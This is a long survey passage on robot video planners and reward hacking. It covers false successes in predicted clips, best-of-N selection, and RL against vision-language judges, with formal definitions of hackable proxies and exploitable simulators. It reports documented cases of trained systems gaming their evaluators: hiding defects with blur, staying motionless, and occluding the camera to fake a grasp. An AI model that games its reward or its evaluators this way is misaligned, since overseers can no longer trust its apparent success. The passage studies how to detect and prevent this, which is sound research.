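Sometimes the decoded movement would move the object correctly, but the arm cannot carry it out. *GenVid2Robot* (2026) checks that objects in a generated clip move as rigid bodies before it sends anything to the robot. The system failed in 11 of 80 trials. In eight of those failures, the clip passed the check, but the movement took the arm close to the edge of its reach, into an awkward posture or towards a collision.

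### Where most failures begin

Ye and colleagues report that most of DreamZero's failures come from errors in video generation, and that the policy faithfully executes whatever the video predicts. They found the same pattern after using 30 minutes of data to adapt DreamZero to a second robot.

The DreamZero paper does not report how many failures were examined, what share were due to video or how the cause of each was decided. The two failures it illustrates, with the marker and the bread, show the wrong plan, so "video generation errors" includes misread instructions as well as false physics. There is some indirect evidence that video errors cause failures. The 5-billion-parameter version of DreamZero averaged 21% progress on easy pick-and-place tasks, compared with 50% for the 14-billion-parameter version, and was more prone to visual errors that carried over into its actions. But one network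 produces both the video and the actions, so shrinking it could have made the actions worse directly.

VERA's developers compared it with DreamZero on the same real arm. On simple instructions to push or pick up an object, DreamZero succeeded 90% of the time, VERA 60% and π0.5 30%. In VERA's failed runs, the predicted video consistently showed the robot completing the task, and the error came from converting that video into actions. In a harder test, the robot had to find and press a button hidden behind a wall and visible to only one of three cameras. DreamZero's predicted video failed to show the robot doing this, while VERA produced a workable plan and carried it out.

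These results help reconcile Ye's and Qiu's findings. DreamZero generates video and actions together, so its actions tend to match its video even when the video is wrong. VERA's planner never trains on actions, which may preserve more of the video model's ability to reason about a scene, but the robot then depends on the decoder to turn the predicted video into correct actions. Neither pattern necessarily holds for all robots that act from predicted video.

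The number of video failures also depends on which clips reach the robot. *NovaPlan* (2026) attributes none of its failures on three long tasks to video generation. The components that failed most often were 3D tracking (20.0%) and depth estimation (12.9%). But NovaPlan discards infeasible clips and generates new ones before the robot moves, and it counts a video failure only if every clip in a set is infeasible. Among individual clips of irregular assembly parts, only 17 of 64 were feasible in one layout and 16 of 40 in another.

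*NovaFlow* (2025), which also filters its clips, found that most failures happened during grasping and execution. *Dex4D* (2026), however, found that all failures in its planning stage came from errors in the generated video, and none from the tracking or depth estimates. For a fair comparison, developers would have to run every clip, including those they would normally reject, and judge each clip separately from the movement decoded from it.

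### Why predictions lean towards success

Much of the optimism comes from training on successful attempts, as described earlier. VERA's planner is typical. For the real arm, its developers trained it on 39,816 recordings, all from the part of DROID that contains successes.

Whether a grip on a mug holds depends partly on things the first image doesn't show, such as the mug's weight and how slippery the handle is. A planner that had also been trained on failures would sometimes show the mug slipping.

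Learned simulators share this tendency, which *MiraBench* calls "optimism bias". Xu and colleagues found that extra recordings of successful attempts did not improve their model the way recordings of failures did. However, training on failed attempts with a cup did not clearly help with picking up cubes. They estimated that before this extra training, the model predicted success for about 90% of failures on the cup task. That figure is probably too high, because human viewers counted fewer of the predictions as successes than the automatic measure did.

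### Why a good-looking clip can still fail

Zhao and colleagues used two vision-language models to rate the physical plausibility of clips from eleven versions of eight video models. The ratings had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the robot's success rate when it executed the clips. LTX 2.3 had the highest plausibility rating but the lowest success rate, 3.9%. The most successful generator, SeedDance 2.0, reached only 16.5%.

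One reason is that most of the picture doesn't affect whether the robot succeeds. In a frame of 640 by 480 pixels, a contact area of 30 by 30 pixels makes up about 0.3% of the image. A generator can get the kitchen, the lighting and the arm right but misplace the fingertips, with little effect on the training loss or an overall quality score. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Wan 2.2 further on robot footage from the same simulator. The clips looked more like real robot motion, but the success rate rose only from 4.4% to 4.9% after 2,000 training steps and was back at 4.4% after 7,000.

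Another reason is that the automatic judges were poor. Human raters gave LTX 2.3 the lowest plausibility score of all. Zhao and colleagues say that the human ratings confirm the mismatch between looks and success, but their published averages suggest otherwise. Across the same eleven versions, success correlates at about 0.64 with human plausibility ratings and at about 0.88 with the raters' guesses about how execution would go. Eleven averages are a small sample, and a correlation between models doesn't show that people can pick out the good clips from a single model. Still, the result suggests that people can see a good deal that the judges miss. Khose and colleagues also found automatic judges unreliable. Their best judge agreed with human annotators 74.4% of the time on whether a clip completed the task. Some judges were too generous and others too strict, and combining them did not fix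 the problem.

1X's experience suggests that a robot will almost always fail when the predicted clip looks visibly bad, but may also fail when the clip looks good. When 1X had NEO carry out the best-looking of eight clips for "pull tissue", the robot still failed in most attempts.

### Why this is not reward hacking

A false success in a basic video policy's prediction is not reward hacking, although both involve something that looks like success and isn't. Reward hacking requires an optimiser that raises a proxy score, and a basic video policy has no such score.

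The training loss is an imperfect proxy, since developers want clips that a robot can execute and the loss measures only resemblance to footage. However, in reward hacking the bad behaviour scores better than the intended behaviour would, and a clip with a false success does not. If the recorded attempt failed, predicting success raises the loss. If the error is a small gap between finger and mug, it barely affects the loss, so it can persist, but training doesn't favour it.

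1X chooses among versions of its planner using a score that measures the accuracy of the movements extracted from the predicted video, so a version doesn't score higher just because its videos appear to show success.

Developers should test for ordinary prediction errors differently from false successes found by an optimiser. They can estimate the rate of ordinary errors by having the robot attempt a random sample of predicted clips. If it fails to reproduce the success shown in 20 out of 100 clips, the true rate is probably between 13% and 29%, and it should stay in that range while the scenes and tasks remain similar. An optimiser that searches for high-scoring clips would make that estimate unreliable, because it could favour the false successes that the score fails to detect.

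Prediction errors and reward hacking also have different remedies. Developers can reduce prediction errors without changing a reward, by using stereo cameras, recordings of failed attempts or a better inverse dynamics model. They can find many of these errors by comparing the prediction with what the camera later records. A more capable video generator should also help when the video is at fault, whereas optimising harder against a flawed score can make a robot worse.

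A small change to a system can turn a prediction error into reward hacking. If developers generate eight clips and have the robot follow the one that a judge rates as most successful, a clip with a gap between finger and mug that the judge can't see can get a higher rating than one that shows the robot fumbling and recovering.

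## Reward hacking when predicted videos are scored

One simple argument is that a video policy cannot reward hack, because reward hacking requires optimising a proxy score for the task and a video policy does not optimise one.

The second premise comes from UniPi, which Du and colleagues designed partly to avoid numerical rewards. They presented this as a practical advantage and did not claim that it prevents reward hacking.

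The first premise is true by definition. The second is true of UniPi as its developers tested it, and of NEO when it generates one clip and follows it. But many clips show the wrong task or a success that the robot can't reproduce, so developers have good reason to start scoring them. They do so in three ways:

- Reinforcement learning changes the planner's weights so that it generates high-scoring clips more often.
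- Best-of-N selection leaves the weights alone. The planner generates several clips, and the robot follows the one with the highest score.
- Checkpoint selection compares versions of the planner saved during training and keeps the one with the best score.

Once a developer does any of these things, the second premise is false.

### An early case

Four of UniPi's developers ran into the problem within a year. *Video Language Planning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for planning long robot tasks, such as arranging scattered blocks in a line. A vision-language model proposes several next steps in words, and a video model generates several clips of each. A second vision-language model estimates from the last frame of each clip how many steps remain. The system keeps the clip with the lowest estimate and repeats the search from its last frame.

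The search found clips that scored well because of the video model's mistakes. In some, an important object had teleported to where it was supposed to be. In others, the final image hid a part of the scene that would have counted against the plan. The model had not been trained to exploit the score, but it made such mistakes occasionally, and the search selected them because they looked like rapid progress.

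Du and colleagues responded by discarding any clip that improved the estimate by more than a fixed amount. This removes clips in which a block crosses the table in one step, but not those in which it slides a centimetre without being pushed. They do not report how often either error passed the filter.

Searching for plans with a score that can be gamed can still improve a robot's behaviour, at least while the optimisation is limited. For the line task, people judged that 4% of the video plans succeeded without search and 56% with the largest search. In a separate simulated test of the same task, the robot's completion rate rose from 0% to 16% as the search grew.

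### Training the planner on a score

Reinforcement learning applies more pressure than a search because it changes the planner itself. The systems below use versions of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each starting image and instruction, the planner generates a group of clips, often eight or sixteen, and a reward model scores each one. Training then compares each score, r_i, with the rest of its group:

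A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

An update makes the denoising steps that led to clips with a positive A_i more likely, and those that led to clips with a negative A_i less likely. A_i depends only on score differences within the group, so even if all eight clips fail, some will usually score above average. Training then reinforces whatever raised those scores, which might be a slightly better attempt at the task or a blur that hides a mistake.

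Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, a June paper that they revised in October, examined what happens when developers train robot video generators this way. They give a formal condition for reward hacking:

J(π_hack) > J(π_intended), while TaskEval(π_hack) ≪ TaskEval(π_intended)

Here π is a way of generating clips, J is its average proxy score, and TaskEval measures how well the clips accomplish the task. The condition holds when a planner that fails at the task gets a higher proxy score than one that accomplishes it.

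They trained on two general-purpose reward models for video, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex, and found four recurring patterns in clips that scored high but did not show the task being done.

| Pattern | Task in the published example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, shadow or an obstruction hides a defect | Move two cans to opposite sides of a tray | 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality |
| The robot hardly moves | Adjust a sofa cushion while gripping it | 2.76 out of 5 for matching the instruction |
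| The background becomes simpler | Move a green object towards a tray in a workshop | 0.80 out of 1 for visual quality |
| The apparent success breaks physical laws | Open a cardboard tissue box with both arms | 3.0 out of 5 for physics |

The first three patterns reduce the risk of visible errors. A still arm can't bend in the wrong place, and a plain background has fewer details to get wrong.

These examples are weaker evidence of hacking than they first appear. Two of the four scores are middling, and other scores for the same clips were poor. The clip of the cans got only 0.35 out of 1 for matching the text, and the clip of the tissue box got 1 out of 5. The reward models therefore detected some of the failure, although high scores for appearance could offset the low ones in a system that adds them together. The formal condition also requires the scores of correct clips for the same tasks,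 which the paper does not give. Li and colleagues report that the rewards mostly fluctuated within a narrow range during training. The examples show that a failed clip can score well, but not that training made such clips more common.

### A judge that has to find evidence

Li and colleagues' remedy is a more careful judge, built from a multimodal model and two video-analysis tools. It works in six steps:

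1. The model looks at 32 evenly spaced frames and records what happens, without seeing the instruction. This makes it less likely to report an action just because someone asked for it.
2. Separately, it turns the instruction into a list of required actions, objects, order and outcomes. The list is then frozen, so that the judge can't relax a requirement to fit the clip.
3. It compares the two and grades task completion, physical plausibility and visual quality, citing frames as evidence.
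4. It returns to doubtful points, enlarging parts of the picture. One tool tracks points as they move, and another measures how surprising the clip is to a model that predicts video. Their results serve as evidence and do not add to the reward directly.
5. It checks for missed requirements, invented requirements and contradictions, with up to three rounds of corrections based on the images.
6. Fixed rules turn the grades into a reward. A clip gets zero if the evidence shows failure, or if something essential can't be verified. If the judging process itself breaks down, the result is invalid and the training run must retry or ignore it.

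Before the zero-credit rule, the reward is

R = (0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V) × (0.5 + 0.5P)

T is 1 for a completed task, 0.8 for a mostly completed one, 0.45 for a partial one and 0 for a failure. P is 1 for plausible motion, 0.75 for minor defects and 0.25 for major ones. V is 1 for a clear picture, 0.8 for a slightly degraded one and 0.3 for a badly degraded one.

Without the zero-credit rule, the formula would reward a robot for standing still. A clear, physically plausible clip in which nothing happens has T = 0, P = 1 and V = 1, which gives 0.30. A partial attempt with major physical defects and a slightly degraded picture has T = 0.45, P = 0.25 and V = 0.8, which gives 0.28. Training would therefore favour the motionless clip. With the rule, the motionless clip gets 0 and the flawed attempt still gets 0.28. The rule also removes the advantage of hiding a failure, because a blurred failure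 and a visible one both get zero.

Li and colleagues tested the judge on 180 videos. In 60 of them, the robot failed or the outcome wasn't visible, so the correct reward was zero. VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex gave all 60 a positive score, although this test is harsh on models that rarely output exactly zero. The table shows how many of the 60 the judge gave a positive reward when using each of two multimodal models.

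| Judge | Doubao 2.1 Pro | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Model scores the clip directly | 50 | 57 |
| All checks, but no final rule for failures | 48 | 51 |
| Full judge | 0 | 3 |

The final failure rule accounts for almost all of the improvement. Of 20 clips that showed real progress, the full judge wrongly gave zero to no clips with Doubao and one with Qwen, so it was not simply rejecting everything. The other checks matter too. When the researchers removed the first step, in which the model watches without the instruction, both versions gave positive rewards to six of the 60 clips.

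The test has serious limits, most of which Li and colleagues acknowledge. They tested the judge on the same 180 videos they had used to develop it through 16 versions, and the reference labels came from software. Doubao rated 98.9% of the rewards as reasonable, but it had also produced them. Many of the difficult clips were ordinary recordings that the researchers had edited, for example by repeating the first frame throughout or by shrinking later frames to 6 by 4 pixels. A planner trained against the judge could exploit subtler errors, such as a gripper closing two millimetres short of a mug, which leaves no blur or missing frames.

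Training on the new reward raised three planners' scores on a robotics benchmark by 0.8, 3.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. The benchmark uses another vision-language model to answer questions about the clips, and no robot carried out the actions shown. Li and colleagues also changed the sampling method, adding more randomness where the picture moves. With the new reward but an older sampling method, one planner scored 84.0, compared with 83.9 before training. The reward alone may therefore have contributed little, though the image sizes in the two tests may have differed. Li and colleagues say that independent human ratings and matched training trials are still needed, and that video benchmarks don't establish that a robot performs better.

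### A judge that made the planner worse

Mazes allow a cleaner test because software can check the answer. In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan to generate videos of an object moving through a maze from start to goal. They first trained it on correct examples, then used reinforcement learning with different rewards. One reward came from a vision-language judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which rated whether the video solved the maze. The other came from software that tracked the object and compared its path with the known solution.

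| Planner, on regular mazes | Follows the correct path exactly | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 76.4% |
| Trained on the judge's score | 11.1% | 55.6% |
| Trained on the tracked path | 61.1% | 75.0% |

Training on the judge's score made the planner worse. The object moved smoothly along paths that looked plausible but were wrong. The judge gave one video with visible glitches a perfect score of 1.0, and its written analysis reported no glitches. Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge was responding to signs of purposeful movement, such as a visible object heading for the goal, without checking the route.

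This is much stronger evidence than the four patterns above because it includes the planner's real performance before and after training. Its one gap is that the published results don't include the judge's average score over the course of training. The drop in real performance fits hacking well, but reinforcement learning can also damage a model when the reward is mostly noise.

A planner can also game a reward that depends only on the object's tracked path, by removing a wall in a later frame and sending the object through the gap. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues added a term that compares the maze in later frames with the maze in the first. Even with this term, the measure of how well the maze stayed intact fell from 94.1% to 73.0% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a decrease they say needs further investigation. The checkable reward also did not help everywhere. On irregular mazes,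 the share of exactly correct paths fell from 56.9% to 47.9%.

Unlike mazes, most household tasks have no known solution to check a video against. For robot navigation, Liu and colleagues instead rewarded predicted videos for resembling a recording of a robot making the same journey. This method needs no judge, but it requires a recording for every training example and penalises other good routes. Developers who want to train on new tasks without recordings will probably use a learned judge. *ReWorld* (2026), which trains robot video generators with a learned reward model, acknowledges that any such model can be vulnerable to hacking.

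### Rewarding movements instead of pictures

Another approach scores the movements that a clip implies. In EVA, the system mentioned earlier for its examples of arms that bend or jump, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards*, run an inverse dynamics model on each generated clip and calculate how fast each joint would have to move, how sharply it would accelerate, and how abruptly the acceleration would change. The last of these is called jerk. The reward is

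R = −(λ₁ · jerk penalty + λ₂ · acceleration penalty + λ₃ · excess speed + λ₄ · excess acceleration)

The λs are fixed weights. The first two terms penalise movement that isn't smooth, and the last two apply only when a movement exceeds the robot's limits. The reward is easy to calculate because no robot has to carry out the clip.

At first, training on this reward improved the planner. People rated 210 clips from each version of the planner, and the share with a physically consistent arm rose from 70.5% to 91.4%. When a simulated robot carried out the decoded actions on 21 tasks, success rose from 45.8% to 52.3%. The planner might have learned to produce clips that only this inverse dynamics model would decode into smooth actions, so Wang and colleagues also decoded the clips with a second model that had played no part in the reward. Success rose by almost as much, from 43.5% to 49.7%, so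 the gain did not come from exploiting the first model.

The reward does not depend on any part of the task, such as the instruction, the object or whether the gripper touches anything. The human ratings reflect this, as 90.5% of clips followed the instruction before training and 89.5% did after.

Another flaw in the reward is that a clip of a robot that never moves gets the highest possible score. The robot's speed, acceleration and jerk are all zero, so every penalty is zero. Any useful movement has to start and stop, which lowers the score. A planner that maximised this reward with no other constraint would generate videos of a motionless robot.

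With prolonged training, Wang and colleagues saw the planner begin to exploit the reward. Some high-scoring clips were nearly static, and others showed wrong contacts or an unrealistic arm. To limit this, they penalised the planner for moving too far from its original behaviour and stopped training early, after 136 steps in the simulated setting and 46 in the real one. They decided when to stop by checking separate clips to see whether the arm stayed intact and the task progressed, rather than by relying on the reward, which was still generally rising.

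In EVA, smoothness was a useful proxy while jerky arm movements were a common cause of failure. Once training had fixed many of those movements, the easiest remaining way to raise the score was to do less.

### Choosing the best of eight clips

Choosing the best of several predicted clips is a weaker form of optimisation. 1X tried it on "pull tissue", the task the planner sometimes misread as lifting the box. NEO succeeded 30% of the time with one clip per attempt and 45% of the time when it followed the best of eight. 1X says a person can choose the clip and a vision-language model could automate the choice, but it leaves the study of selection methods to future work.

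Suppose each clip independently has a 30% chance of leading to success, and a perfect selector always picks a good clip if there is one. The robot then fails only if all eight clips are bad:

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94

The result, 45%, is far below 94%. The selector may have been poor at recognising good clips, or the clips may not have been independent. For example, the box might have been out of comfortable reach in half the attempts, so that no clip could work, while each clip had a 60% chance in the other half. A single clip would then still succeed 30% of the time, but a perfect selector would reach only about 50%, so 45% would be close to the best possible result. Success may also depend on things that no clip shows, such as how the tissue tears.

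The improvement is uncertain because 1X does not give the number of attempts. If it made 20 per condition, the percentages would correspond to six and nine successes, a difference that could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues found a similar gain in simulation. Choosing the best of four clips according to EVA's reward raised success on three tasks from 53.0% to 63.3%.

Neither case shows evidence of hacking, since real success went up. The danger comes from clips that the selector scores above real successes. In an invented example, 30% of clips would succeed, 65% would visibly fail, and 5% are false successes in which the tissue glides out without the fingers gripping it. The selector scores the smooth gliding highest, then the real successes, then the failures, and the robot follows the top-rated clip.

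| Clips to choose from | Chosen clip appears to succeed | Chosen clip is a false success | Robot succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 5% | 30% |
| 4 | 82% | 19% | 64% |
| 8 | 97% | 34% | 63% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 56% | 44% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 96% | 4% |

The robot's success rate more than doubles at first, because the judge is usually choosing between real successes and visible failures. After that, adding clips lowers it. A set of 64 clips nearly always includes a false success, and the judge picks it. A developer who saw only the first two columns would think the system kept improving.

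### How far selection can go

Selection can change the planner's behaviour only so much. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves a limit for language models that applies equally to clips:

D_KL(best of n ‖ planner) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Here it is the average, over the clips the selector chooses, of the natural logarithm of each clip's probability with selection divided by its probability without it. For eight clips, the limit is ln 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For 64 clips, it is about 3.2 nats.

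The selector can choose a false success only if at least one of the eight clips is a false success, and the chance of that is at most eight times the chance for a single clip. The same limit applies to any other kind of clip, so an error that appears once in 10,000 clips can appear in at most one of every 1,250 choices. In the invented example, false successes rise from 5% to 34%, just under the limit of 40%.

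Selection is therefore fairly safe when errors are rare, but much less safe when they are common. A planner trained mostly on successful demonstrations may produce false successes quite often. The limit also applies only to a single choice, and a search like the one in *Video Language Planning* makes many choices in a row. A robot that picks the best of eight clips at ten successive steps can accumulate up to 12 nats.

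Reinforcement learning has no comparable built-in limit. Each update starts from the planner the last one produced, so an error that starts out in one clip in 10,000 can become common if it scores well whenever it appears. A penalty for diverging from the original planner, like EVA's, discourages large changes but doesn't rule them out.

### Choosing a version of the planner

1X uses a score to choose among saved versions of its planner, which is the mildest of the three uses. The company measures the distance between the decoded and recorded actions with dynamic time warping. This method stretches or compresses one sequence to line it up with the other, so a correct movement at a different speed isn't heavily penalised.

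The comparison with a real recording makes this score hard to game. A motionless robot would get the highest possible score from EVA's reward, but it scores badly here because the recorded arm moved. Each version also learned from the ordinary video loss, not from the score, so any version that exploits a weakness in the score must do so by chance.

Because the score covers the whole movement, a hand that follows the recorded path closely can still score well if it stops a centimetre short of the tissue. A clip in which NEO successfully uses the other hand scores badly. Choosing versions by this score could favour those that imitate the operators' usual movements over those that find other ways to do a task.

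The optimisation pressure on the score grows if developers also use it to compare hundreds of training runs with different data and settings. Each comparison selects slightly for a higher score, so together the developers' choices optimise for it. A second measure that played no part in those choices would help to reveal this, as EVA's second inverse dynamics model did.

1X also says it discards clips with infeasible movements, using measurements from the inverse dynamics model. This is another form of selection, although 1X's main robot results use a single generated clip per attempt.

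### Testing whether the gap widens

A planner can have a high score and a low success rate without any hacking, because a judge may simply be too generous. What distinguishes hacking is how the two change as optimisation increases. Let *k* be the amount of optimisation, such as the number of clips to choose from or the number of training steps:

gap(k) = S(k) − T(k)

S(k) is the share of chosen clips that the judge accepts as successes, and T(k) is the share that the robot actually completes. If the gap between them comes from ordinary error, it may be large but should stay about the same as *k* grows. Hacking makes the gap widen because the optimiser selects more of the clips that the judge wrongly accepts. In the invented tissue example, the gap is 5 percentage points with one clip, 34 with eight and 96 with 64.

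To run the test, developers would use the same tasks and starting scenes at several levels of optimisation, including none. At each level, the robot would carry out a random sample of the chosen clips, and people or sensors would record whether it succeeded. The judge that chose the clips can't also supply T, because its mistakes would then appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out.

Random errors in a judge's scores can widen the gap between those scores and real success even if the judge has no particular flaw to exploit, because the highest of 64 scores will usually be too high. Such errors limit how much selection can help, but they shouldn't push real success below the rate for a clip chosen at random. A drop below that rate is much stronger evidence that optimisation is exploiting a specific flaw in the judge.

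By this standard, none of the studies of video planners is complete. Li and colleagues found high-scoring failures, but the rewards in their study barely rose. Liu and colleagues found that real performance fell from 33.3% to 11.1%, well below where it started, but did not publish the judge's scores over time. Wang and colleagues saw the reward rise and bad clips appear, but did not count the bad clips. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) does show the full pattern, but in a robot policy that doesn't generate video and learned from a vision-language judge's reward. On a nut-assembly task, the judge's reward rose during training across five random seeds, while the policy never succeeded.

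1X's tissue test already provides real success rates for one clip and for eight. Repeating it with an automatic judge, recording the judge's scores and adding trials with 16 and 64 clips would show whether success keeps rising or starts to fall.

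## The same failures in robots trained on reward

A basic video policy has no score to game until a developer adds one, but a reward-trained agent has one from the start. That score may come from an engineer's formula, a model of human preferences or a vision-language judge.

### When a reward can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. It compares two rewards, the true one that the designers care about and the proxy that the agent is trained on. J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the average totals that a policy π earns under each. The pair is *hackable* if the agent could follow two policies, π and π′, for which

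J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Otherwise, it is unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally, so the true reward is one point per room. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on that proxy but lower on the true reward.

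That second result holds only if the robot always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on average under both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's true reward, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not remove the problem.

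For a finite list of policies, there is nearly always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof that such a proxy exists does not help anyone find it without knowing the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A hackable proxy may never cause trouble, because training may never reach the policies on which the two rewards disagree. A robot fully trained on the attic-and-bedroom proxy cleans both rooms, which is a decent result. The paper cites an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-written proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

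*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what engineers worry about. It starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates its condition for a hackable proxy as

J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(reference policy)

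Suppose the reference robot cleans each room 60% of the time, which is worth 1.8 points to the owner. Training on the attic alone can produce a robot worth 1 point, which counts as hacking because it is less than 1.8. Training on the attic and the bedroom produces one worth at least 2, so it isn't hacking. The maze planner also fell below its starting point when it trained on a judge's score.

### Two early cases

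In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the arm never learned the task, because random movements almost never produce a stack. So they added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. The arm received 0.125 for getting its fingers around the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for stacking it.

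These extra rewards caused new failures. In one version, the arm flipped the brick over, because the formula for the grasping reward used the wrong point on the brick. Turning the brick presumably raised that point without a proper lift. In another, the arm held the brick and never stacked it, since letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With the reward corrected, trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. Popov and colleagues also found that a reward for the finished stack alone was enough when practice runs started partway through successful attempts, where a stack was within easy reach.

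The second case involved a reward learned from people. In the method of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A network r̂ learns to predict these choices:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) / [exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) + exp(Σ r̂ over clip 2)]

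The agent then trains to raise r̂, while people keep comparing new clips. OpenAI's public announcement of the method, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The developers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth.

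People approved of the false grasp here, so training made it more common. Ordinary video training, by contrast, does not favour the phantom grasps that appear in predicted clips.

Christiano and colleagues also found that a learned reward can fail if people stop updating it. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training on the video game Pong, the reward network sometimes learned only part of what mattered from the early clips. The agent then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up endless rallies.

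### A judge that rewards unfinished work

A vision-language judge can now replace the person, but it also makes mistakes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* reports the nut-assembly result mentioned earlier, in which the judge's reward rose while the robot never succeeded. The judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available vision-language model. It received frames of a simulated robot and the instruction to pick up a nut and place it onto a peg, then output 1 for done or 0 for not done. For this demonstration, it did so after every time step.

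The researchers measured the judge's errors on clips cut from successful demonstrations, some ending before the task was finished and some after. The table gives the percentage of each kind of clip that the judge marked as done, before and after they improved its instructions.

| Task | Unfinished clips marked done, before | After | Finished clips marked done, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
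| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Put a can in its container | 26.1 | 0 | 100 | 68.8 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.3 |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4 | 0 | 33.3 | 6.7 |

The judge had a false-positive rate of 5.3%, and on the nut task it marked only 0.6% of finished clips as done. An unfinished state was therefore about nine times as likely to earn a reward as a finished one. At those rates, a robot that spent 100 steps on unfinished work would collect about five false rewards, and placing the nut would reduce how often it was rewarded.

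The remedy, called Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instructions before the robot starts learning. A second vision-language model sees a labelled demonstration, the judge's error rates and some of its mistakes, and proposes new wording. The system keeps the new wording if it raises

share of unfinished clips judged correctly + 0.01 × share of finished clips judged correctly

The weights favour avoiding false rewards far more than recognising successes. A judge that always answers 0 would score 1.00 out of 1.01, and once the search finds wording that produces this behaviour, it rarely recovers, so the researchers run it ten times and keep the best result. For the nut, the final wording asks whether a grey circular object sits fully on top of a red cylinder in the last frame, with no visible gap. For the stick task, it describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the judge perceives it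 that way.

In the simulated tasks, where the judge now scored each episode only at the end, the new instructions raised the robot's success rate by up to 40%. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, success after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the generic instructions, and about the same as with a hand-written test of success. That test also has a weakness, because it checks only that the gripper is within a few centimetres of a target position. A robot that had dropped the lid on the way could pass.

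The zero error rates in the table are limited evidence that the judge is reliable, because the search chose the wording on the same clips used to measure them, and all of those clips came from successful demonstrations. None showed a gripper hiding the peg from the camera, or any other trick that a robot might discover during training. The judge's instructions also stay fixed once learning begins, so they could fail in the way seen in Pong. Still, the better success rates suggest that the robots found few such tricks in these tasks.

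### Training inside a learned simulator

Trial and error on a real robot is slow and can break things, so some developers let the robot practise in a learned simulator. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, use a typical loop:

1. A VLA receives the current image and the instruction and proposes eight actions.
2. The simulator, an adapted version of the video generator Wan2.2, receives recent frames and those actions and generates the next eight frames.
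3. The last of these frames become the robot's new view, and the loop repeats until it has produced a complete imagined attempt.
4. A reward model looks at the generated frames and scores them.
5. Reinforcement learning makes actions from high-scoring attempts more likely.

The training can now exploit both the reward model and the simulator. Even with a perfect reward, the agent might learn a movement that picks up the cup only because the simulator lets fingers stick to it.

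*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition to this second problem. The reward stays the same, and J_real(π) and J_sim(π) are the totals that a policy would earn in reality and in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies for which

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π)

The main theorem matches the one for rewards. If the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies as reality does, or either the simulator or reality gives every policy the same value. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid this. The reassuring result for finite lists of policies does not carry over to simulators. The paper gives a small task with three policies in which no useful unexploitable simulator exists, because every possible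 simulator ranks the three the same way.

Most of these reversals could be tiny, so the paper also asks when a large one is impossible. It calls a simulator ε-exploitable if reality and the simulator disagree about two policies by more than ε each. Let δ be the simulator's largest error for any situation and action, measured as the total variation distance between the predicted and real probabilities of what happens next. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. No reversal larger than ε can occur if this horizon is at most

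H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

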